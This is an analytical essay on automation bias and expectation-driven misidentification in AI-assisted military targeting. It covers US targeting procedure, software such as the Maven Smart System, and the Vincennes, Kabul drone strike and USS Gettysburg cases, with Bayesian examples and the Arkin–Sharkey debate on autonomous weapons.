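# Automation bias and expectation-driven error in AI-assisted targeting decisions

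## How a strike decision is made and where software enters it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. Expectation-driven error is a misidentification caused by prior belief rather than the evidence, as when a radar operator who expects an attack mistakes an airliner for a bomber. Both matter in military targeting, which is choosing what to strike and with which weapon, because a misidentification can kill civilians or friendly troops. People made such mistakes long before targeting involved computers. Armed forces now do much of their targeting with decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options, such as possible targets, while a person makes the decision.

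Whether such software reduces misidentification depends a good deal on where in the process it is used. The US military publishes much of its procedure, so the American process serves as the example.

### From nomination to strike

Suppose a drone films trucks entering and leaving a warehouse at night on the edge of a town, and an analyst suspects that the warehouse stores missiles. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides what follows into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the result.

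In the second phase, the analyst nominates the warehouse as a target, opens an electronic folder for it and enters it in a target database, with its location, a code for its function and a statement of its value to the enemy. From then on, most people who deal with the warehouse will work from this record, and few of them will watch the drone video.

The next step is target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate before a strike is approved. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the command sends the folder to four intelligence agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Each agency concurs, concurs with comments, does not concur, or abstains. The agencies vote only on whether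 the record describes the warehouse correctly; others decide whether to strike it. An agency with no reporting of its own on the site abstains, so a result with no objections can rest on fewer than four independent assessments. The agencies normally have ten working days to answer, or 48 hours if the command can justify the shorter deadline, and a session should cover about twenty targets.

It is not entirely clear how firmly the rules require this check. The 2016 standards allow commanders to forgo vetting but advise against it, because skipping it may significantly raise the operation's risk. The 2018 doctrine calls vetting optional and discourages commands from vetting everything. The agencies can vet only a limited number of targets, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them to concentrate on those with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. This is a reasonable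 way to ration scarce experts, but it means that someone must already suspect that a record is wrong before the agencies check it.

Records also go out of date. The standards call for a second vetting only when someone observes a significant change in what the site does, so this check depends on someone watching the site. As a backstop, each command limits how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. A target whose intelligence is older than that should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again.

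Operations officers and a legal adviser then validate the target. They assume the warehouse is a missile store and ask whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If so, it goes on a list of valid targets, with or without restrictions. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools and other protected places. If the description of the warehouse is wrong, the lawyer's reasoning can be sound and still not apply to the actual building.

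Specialists also estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended harm to civilians and civilian property around the target. In an instruction on this subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) told commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver if intelligence showed no sign of change nearby. Analysts also had to assume that a school or clinic on a military site still served its protected purpose unless they could confirm otherwise. A footnote narrows the imagery rule, however: it creates no duty to refresh the target database. A recent picture of the neighbourhood can therefore accompany an old description of the target itself. (These limits may have changed. A course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a version of the instruction dated July 2024.)

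The commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list of targets, and planners turn the approved list into orders. For aircraft, this daily planning cycle has a lead time of 72 hours, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Before anyone fires, the force must also have positive identification of the target, through visual recognition, electronic signals or other sensors. This is a substantive check for a moving vehicle, but for a building it may establish little more than that the aircraft has found the right one.

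### When there are only minutes

For targets that appear without warning, the doctrine has a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It still includes the legal review and the collateral estimate, but staff may run the steps in parallel. The sequence gets even shorter when the system that detects a target can also attack it, as an armed surveillance aircraft can. Finding and fixing then happen almost together, and the remaining steps follow with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

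An air-defence crew always has to make this decision quickly. An aircraft approaching at 900 kilometres an hour will be overhead five minutes after the crew first notices it 75 kilometres away. In that time the crew must work out what it is, try to warn it off and decide whether to fire. The crew has no time to send a target folder to other agencies for review, and waiting is dangerous because the aircraft may be about to attack. It has to rely on a screen, a few instruments and what it already believes about who is likely to be flying there.

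In planned targeting, a mistaken belief can remain in a database for years while many people handle it, whereas in air defence a handful of people under threat form the belief and cause harm by acting on it within minutes.

### Where software enters

An officer who can say no has a real choice only if they also have time to reach a different answer and some evidence that did not come from the software's conclusion. The main kinds of targeting software differ a lot in how much time and independent evidence they leave the officer.

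Image classifiers are used at the start of the process, where they search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles or launchers and label each one. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. With a clear image and a few minutes to study it, the analyst can make a real choice, but only about what the classifier has marked. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites the figure to show why the military wanted automation. The same volume makes it unlikely that anyone will check most of what a classifier doesn't mark.

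Identification friend or foe, the oldest tool of the group, helps establish whether an aircraft is friendly. A radio set on the ship or at the missile battery sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a civilian aircraft, or a friendly one with a broken transponder, cannot give the military reply either. The crew has to interpret the silence, and their expectations can influence how they do so.

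Data-fusion platforms gather the output of many sensors and databases into one display. The US military's main AI-enabled platform for targeting and intelligence is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, largely to analyze drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Every US regional command was using the system by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven uses computer vision to find possible targets and marks them with yellow boxes on live video. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missile units within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all without leaving the program.

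The gain in speed is large. In exercises, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. According to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In principle, a platform like this could give people far more time to check each target, but a command could also use the saved time to work on more targets. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover staff and pace, not misidentified targets, so they don't show whether rigour is maintained. At the opening of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A vetting session covers about twenty targets, so vetting 1,000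 would take about fifty sessions, and any full vetting must mostly have happened well before the war.

Language models are the newest addition. In Maven they answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. The model was Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute over permitted uses led the Pentagon to order its removal in 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance.

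A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, gives an example of how such a decision might unfold. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and a collateral estimate for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The software offers one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They have a real decision to make, but it is about whether to accept the larger blast radius. The target was identified several steps earlier, and checking that identification would mean going back to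 the intercepts and images, during which time the target could escape.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems shape the decision before the human becomes involved, and note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them. Drawing on the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue similarly in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the software already takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The effect surely varies with workload, since a lawyer who has an afternoon to review one target has time to re-examine any of the earlier steps.

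The most automated weapons can engage targets on their own. The Patriot missile battery and the Aegis system on warships, both in service since the 1980s, can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch them into that mode. The operators then make their main decision when they choose the mode, before they know what will fly into range, and afterward they can at most interrupt the system.

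Software is also moving from advising on strikes to helping carry them out. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of Palantir's platform can now run automatically until a person approves the target, after which the software links sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A person still decides, but the quality of that decision depends on what the soldier can see and how much time they have. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

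### Names for the errors

Researchers use several overlapping terms for what can go wrong. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A civilian or friendly person or object classified as a legitimate target | An analyst lists a grain store as a missile store. |
| Miss | A real target or threat that goes unrecognised | A crew takes an incoming missile for a light aircraft. |
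| Automation bias | Relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, in place of one's own checking | An officer approves a ranked list without opening any of the images behind it. |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong automated advice | A classifier labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher, and the crew fires. |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automation did not flag it | No warning appears on the screen, and the analyst overlooks the clinic next door. |
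| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is correct, or more reliable than the alternative | Software correctly marks a vehicle as an ambulance, and an officer who distrusts it orders the strike. |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking, noticing or weighting evidence that fits what one already believes | An analyst sure of the missile store counts every truck as a delivery and skips over the bakery's name on the doors. |
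| Scenario fulfilment | Reading incoming data as the scenario one was trained for or warned of, even when the data contradict it | A crew drilled for diving attacks reports a climbing aircraft as descending. |

Automation bias takes two forms, commission errors and omission errors. These terms describe how a person used the software, whereas false positives and misses describe the resulting classification, so the two pairs don't correspond one to one. The analyst who overlooks the clinic has made an omission error, and civilians may well die as a result. The table includes algorithm aversion because people who distrust software in general reject good warnings along with bad ones. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means using knowledge of how reliable automated advice is to follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

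Anyone who interprets an ambiguous signal starts from a prior, the probability they give to a hypothesis such as "this aircraft is hostile" before considering the new evidence. A good prior makes identification more accurate, so expectation is not itself a fault. It can cause errors when the prior is wrong or so strong that no evidence can shift it.

A classifier is not briefed about an imminent attack, which is the best reason to hope that it will correctly identify the bakery where the analyst saw missiles. But people chose the images it was trained on and wrote the database entries that a fusion platform displays. A person who no longer expects an attack may also come to expect that the software is right. Software may therefore avoid expectation-driven error, inherit it, or move it to another point in the process.

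## How expectation misleads people who identify targets

The best evidence of how expectation misleads people who identify targets comes from the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computers recorded what the sensors detected and which buttons the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the crew's accounts with the data almost second by second. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the accounts differed from the data. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who told him the crew may have engaged in scenario fulfilment, reading the data as the attack they were waiting for.

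### How a warning becomes a false report

The error usually begins with a sensible belief. After receiving a warning or hearing of a recent attack, a crew thinks the next unidentified aircraft is more likely to be hostile. Someone then interprets an ambiguous signal as the threat they expected. Most signals in air defence are ambiguous enough to be misread this way. For example, a pilot who doesn't answer radio calls may be attacking, or may be busy with take-off and tuned to another frequency.

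When later data don't fit the first label, the crew may discount them as noise or enemy deception. In the extreme case, someone perceives the opposite of what the screen displays. Meanwhile, the first label spreads through the crew. One operator says "fighter", a second repeats it, and a third who hears both mistakes one observation for two.

Some of this is sound reasoning, and a calculation with invented numbers helps to separate the sound part from the error. Suppose that 80 per cent of attacking aircraft descend towards the ship and 20 per cent climb, while 95 per cent of airliners leaving a nearby airport climb. A crew sees an aircraft climbing. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then takes each result as a share of the total. If the crew's prior for "hostile" was 50 per cent, it falls to about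 17 per cent. If the prior was 95 per cent, the results are 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for hostile and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for civilian, which leaves an 80 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. So a crew with good grounds for a strong prior can weigh contrary evidence properly and still be worried.

If an operator on the second crew is so sure of an attack that he misreads the climb as a descent, the same rule gives a 99.7 per cent probability of attack. The climb should have lowered the crew's confidence, but the misreading raised it. The crew has counted its prior twice, once openly and once through the misreading it produced, and this double counting distinguishes scenario fulfilment from ordinary caution.

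### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The crew had plenty of reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to the airfield at Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had patrolled from there every day since. Iranian fighters had also taken off from there during a battle with US ships in April. Intelligence warned of an unusual assault over the Fourth of July weekend. One standing order required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and another warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. A crew that took this warning seriously could hardly treat an airliner's normal behavior as a sign that it was harmless.

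On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Flight 655 took off at 06:47 GMT from Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. The cruiser's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, and an operator gave it the standing label. The identification operator checked the airline timetable, which listed the flight as leaving 27 minutes earlier. At about 06:50 he announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that tag to the aircraft on the large screens.

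A minute later the ship told its headquarters that it intended to fire at 20 miles unless the fighter turned away. Headquarters had no live data to check this against and agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Around the same time an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He received correct altitude reports until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the air picture, began to report incorrectly that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles struck 38 seconds later.

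The official figures for how long Rogers had to decide differ, partly because they measure different things. Fogarty counted 3 minutes 40 seconds from when Rogers first knew of a possible threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, counted about four minutes but judged that Rogers really had under one minute to decide. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Rogers had less than five minutes. Rogers spent much of that time dealing with the boats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

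The recorded data differed from the crew's reports on nearly everything that mattered:

| | What the ship's computers recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760, a format any aircraft can use | Mode II, code 1100, a military format |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 383 knots at impact | 445 knots |
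| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the usual airline route and turning to attack |

### Which machine was wrong?

Aegis, the ship's combat system, linked its radar, computers and missiles. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* recalled the Navy's fear that the public would blame Aegis for mistaking an airliner for a fighter. On that account, the crew trusted a faulty system, which would make this an early case of automation bias. The rival account is that Aegis was right and the crew overrode it. Whether the system or the crew was at fault has to be settled separately for the transponder error and the altitude error.

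The false transponder reading was probably a real reply from another aircraft. The identification operator had a box, separate from the main display, that listed transponder replies from one patch of sky, and he had to move that patch by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol on the main display moved towards the ship, but the patch stayed over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered the ship's query. Its reply would have appeared in the box while the operator was following the airliner, and he took it for the airliner's. Intelligence had linked the code in that reply to Iranian F-14s.

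Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had replied, but the rest of this account fits the recordings well. The main computer matched transponder replies to aircraft separately, and it never attached a military code to Flight 655. A person, not Aegis, identified the aircraft as an F-14, based on one brief reading from a device whose design made the mix-up easy. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

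The altitude error was different, since no instrument is known to have shown a descent before the missiles struck. Crist noted that the coordinator's own read-out would have displayed a climb. The read-out in front of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence would have shown a climb too, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He told the investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

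Rogers was less able to check the altitude himself. The large screens could not display it in real time, and he had set his own to follow the boats. He habitually left the small numerical read-outs to operators better trained to use them, so he relied on others to tell him the altitude.

The crew contradicted correct altitude data, and an operator trusted a genuine reading from another aircraft when identifying the target. Only the second error looks at all like automation bias, and even then the main system had the correct information. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

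His superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it decided the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He did not consider the F-14 label critical either, because without it the aircraft would still have been presumed hostile, and it was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. If Crowe is right, expectation contributed to the error mainly through a standing order that labelled every aircraft from Iran hostile before anyone misread anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him as saying that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The crew therefore required proof of innocence, which an airliner that could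 not hear or understand the warnings could not provide. Crist ordered a correction to the standing order.

### The case against the software

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* places the cause years earlier, in how the military buys and develops software. Military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test the product in sequence. Operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that the concept stage accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety.

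On this theory, late feedback produces confusing displays, leaves hidden hazards undiscovered and makes known ones too costly to fix. Ding applies it to the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft and two later cases. He argues that the way the military developed these systems set operators up to fail, though he doesn't deny that they erred. A system can meet every written requirement and still fail its users, so the Navy's finding that Aegis worked as designed doesn't refute his argument.

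The recordings from the Vincennes give him considerable support. The transponder box did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large screens lacked the one number that would have shown the aircraft was not descending. The controls were also confusing under pressure. One operator asked the system more than twenty times to assign a guidance radar to the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. Both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes to the displays.

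Bad design is another possible explanation for the altitude reports. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers on his read-out. The range of an approaching aircraft always falls, so either mistake would make the aircraft seem to be descending, whatever the crew expected.

I don't think the confusing display fully replaces expectation as an explanation. It explains why errors were easy to make and hard to catch, but not why people who heard "descending" found it so believable that they didn't glance at a number in front of them. The two accounts fit together fairly well, because the design let a mistake through and the expectation of an attack made the mistake sound like real information. Fogarty's findings about the displays also cannot establish that a waterfall process produced them.

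### Kabul, August 2021

Almost everything on the Vincennes happened in under four minutes, but the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 suggests that expectation can also mislead people over several hours. Three days before the strike, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours. It mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a possible attacker and tracked his car across the city. The strike killed three men and seven children.

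Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike, 22 of whom had taken part directly. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him as attributing the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no crime and no single culprit. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as calling what he found an "aggregate process breakdown".

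The clearest contrary evidence appeared two minutes before launch, when, CBS News reported, the drone's video showed a child in the compound and nobody noticed. The equipment seems to have contributed little to the error, since the camera recorded the child. Said worked from the same data as the strike cell, and Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that he faulted the interpretation of the intelligence. The people watching the video were presumably looking for signs of a bomber.

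Watching a suspect for eight hours instead of four minutes can make the team more certain without making it more accurate. The suspect's ordinary errands supply many ambiguous events, and the team may take each one as slight confirmation of its suspicion. This is my reading of how confirmation bias would work in such a case. It is difficult to test because the full report is classified, so outsiders cannot compare the video with the cell's messages as they can compare the tapes and testimony from the Vincennes.

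### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had a different problem. Their equipment was failing, and they expected it to work. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, in the Red Sea, the ship fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornet jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

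The crew had good reason to expect missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy vessels more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they responded to American strikes sooner than the Navy had anticipated. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that observers on the Gettysburg also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, which would mean that anything still approaching the carrier was an enemy. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

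The identification equipment should have corrected them, but it was unreliable. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend-or-foe system had been failing intermittently for weeks. The radar plane overhead also had radar trouble, and the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the operators on duty did not know the friend-or-foe system wasn't working.

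A missing transponder reply is weak evidence of hostility even when the equipment works, and close to worthless when it is faulty. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe system were functioning. The crew therefore had two expectations, one about the enemy and one about the ship's own equipment, and each kept them from questioning the other. A crew that expects a missile won't wonder why the object sends no friendly reply, and a crew that trusts its equipment will take the missing reply as confirmation of a missile. The second mistake is an omission error. The Vincennes crew had the correct information on their consoles, whereas much of the information the Gettysburg crew needed never reached them.

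The crew still had some contrary evidence. The captain knew that commanders had reassigned strike jets to air defence that night, and had called his superiors with concerns about it, so he had reason to expect more friendly aircraft in the air. The network outages were also obvious. Then, at 23:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

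The Navy's explanations differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little joint training, weak backup within the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and its summary does not mention equipment. The investigation itself, as The War Zone quotes it, lists the technical failures at length. Naval officers told reporters that the friend-or-foe fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Training was poor, as the cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, but I put more weight on the equipment than the official summary does. Better-trained operators might have doubted their instruments sooner, but they would still have lacked a reliable way to tell a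 jet from a missile.

### Is "scenario fulfilment" a good explanation?

An investigator who knows that the target was an airliner or an aid worker can pick out every clue that pointed that way. The people on duty saw the same clues among many others, with nothing to show which ones mattered. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said acknowledged this about Kabul, telling reporters that he had weeks to study the data while the strike cell had hours. A child in drone video is easier to spot when the viewer knows that children died there. I would therefore not treat the missed child on its own as strong evidence of bias, because a tired analyst with no expectations might have missed it too.

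Hindsight is a weaker objection in the other two cases. The altitude figure was on the consoles at the time, and seeing that it was rising took no interpretation. The Gettysburg investigators tried to set hindsight aside by judging the captain's decision on the information available to him then, and they still found it wrong.

The Vincennes recordings establish what the ship's computers held, but the ship's list of taped radio circuits does not include the internal one on which the coordinator spoke. Evidence of what he said, and when, comes largely from the memories of people who gave their accounts after learning that they had killed 290 civilians. Some of those memories were certainly wrong. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles, and Fogarty traced this to the wreckage, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck. Several operators also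 misremembered the airliner's civilian code, a mistake that made the aircraft look neither more nor less hostile. Ordinary bad memory therefore explains part of the divergence between data and testimony. The psychiatrist and physiologist arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and their suggestion was tentative.

The best available comparison, a second ship, suggests that the data were readable at the time and not only afterwards. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft under the same general warnings. Members of its crew read the civilian transponder code and judged the aircraft to be an Iranian airliner, and one witness recalled people in the control room yelling about a commercial flight. The captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the aircraft posed no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His stated reasons were the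 aircraft's course, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

The Sides, however, was not fighting off small boats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it, so its captain risked less than Rogers did if he misjudged the aircraft. Because the two ships differed in stress and danger as well as in expectation, we can't use the comparison to determine how much each factor contributed to the error.

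These three cases are also a selective sample, because investigators study the occasions on which an expectation misled someone. Nobody convenes a board when a crew expects a missile, sees an ambiguous signal and correctly shoots down a missile. The Gettysburg's crew reasonably expected a missile in a sea where the Houthis had attacked so often. The cases show that expectation can cause a misidentification, but they don't show how often it does, or whether crews with weaker expectations would make fewer errors overall.

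Even choosing the right prior is hard. In the month before the Vincennes incident, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners, so a crew that assumed "military" whenever an aircraft seemed worth challenging would usually have been right. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the neighbouring air-traffic centre in a single week that July, and the timetable for Bandar Abbas listed ten civilian departures on the day of the shootdown, against roughly one F-14 patrol a day. An estimate based on all aircraft in the area, or on all departures from that airfield, would have put the chance of an airliner much higher than one based on past challenges. The crew had most of these figures in some form, but their screens didn't show which to use.

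Telling crews to expect nothing would not be safe either. A crew with a weak expectation of attack will shoot down fewer airliners, but it will also recognise fewer real attacks in time. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the crew did not recognise the attack in time. American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Rogers had the Stark in mind when he fired in 1988.

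## Whether machines avoid expectation-driven error

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, written about 2010, the roboticist Ronald Arkin was convinced that armed robots that choose their own targets could behave more ethically than human soldiers, though not perfectly. One of his reasons was that robots, which feel no fear, could avoid scenario fulfilment, the mistake he illustrated with the Vincennes.

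### Arkin's argument

Arkin attributes scenario fulfilment to stress, which leads people to settle a question too early. Engineers can build a robot without the fear or anger that clouds a soldier's judgement. It can combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can, so contradictory data are more likely to be considered before it fires. Because it has no need to protect itself, it can also hold its fire when an identification is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. He concludes that "Robots need not be vulnerable to such patterns of behavior."

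The words "need not" make this a claim about what engineers could build, and Arkin offers no experiment to support it. Most of his evidence concerns misconduct rather than misidentification. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants. The survey also found that 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, which is relevant to expectation because in practice it works like a prior that no evidence can change.

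Arkin acknowledged that "daunting problems" remained, including how to build software that can tell combatants from noncombatants. In *Counterpoint*, he later recommended such weapons only for limited uses, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers, guarding a demilitarised zone, or high-intensity war between states. The demilitarised zone is the easiest case for his argument because few civilians enter one, so a machine that assumed every intruder was hostile would usually be right. The same assumption would not have been reliable in the airspace around Bandar Abbas in 1988, which civilian aircraft also used.

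### Sharkey's reply

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, wanted a ban on robots that select and kill targets by themselves. Much of his reply in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) applies to scenario fulfilment, though he never mentions it by name.

He first objected that machine perception was too limited. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might establish that something was a human being, but not much else. Programmers also couldn't specify what a civilian is, since the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant. Arkin's software did not solve this, because it was a layer of rules that relied on other systems, not yet built, to identify what was in front of the weapon and supply any contradicting evidence for the robot to weigh calmly.

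Sharkey also objected to language that suggests robots could have emotions. A paper Arkin co-wrote said engineers could design robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment", which implies that a robot would have emotions unless someone left them out. Sharkey pointed out that landmines and washing machines aren't afraid either. He found the same problem in Arkin's proposal for robot "guilt", a number that rose with each reported violation and disabled the weapon once it passed a limit, much as a thermostat cuts off the heating.

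The objection about perception is now much weaker. Sharkey expected machines to achieve, at most, limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but machine vision has improved much faster. The objection about language holds up better. Scenario fulfilment can result from a strong prior belief as well as from fear, so removing fear leaves the other cause in place. *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow's survey of the debate, treats machine perception separately from the use of context and reasoning, and a prior belief is a simple form of context.

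### Expectation without emotion

In a machine, an expectation is a number that someone typed in or a regularity that the software learned from data. Bayes' rule applies to it just as it does to a crew's expectation. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the new evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the aircraft is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the aircraft is civilian.

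Suppose a sensor flags 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of civilian ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. If 5 per cent of the aircraft in the area are hostile, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19, so the probability that a flagged aircraft is hostile is 32 per cent. Counting aircraft gives the same answer. Of 1,000 aircraft, 50 are hostile and 950 are civilian. The sensor flags 45 of the hostile aircraft and 95 of the civilian ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged aircraft are hostile.

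If the operators assume instead that half the aircraft are hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the same flag gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent probability that the flagged aircraft is hostile. The difference comes entirely from the assumed scenario, since the sensor data are identical.

| Prior probability of "hostile" | If the sensor flags the aircraft | If the sensor does not flag it |
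|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 68% |

The last row resembles the situation on the Vincennes, where the crew in effect required proof that the aircraft was not hostile. A machine with a 95 per cent prior that an aircraft is hostile would still classify it as probably hostile after the sensor had cleared it, even without stress or arithmetical mistakes.

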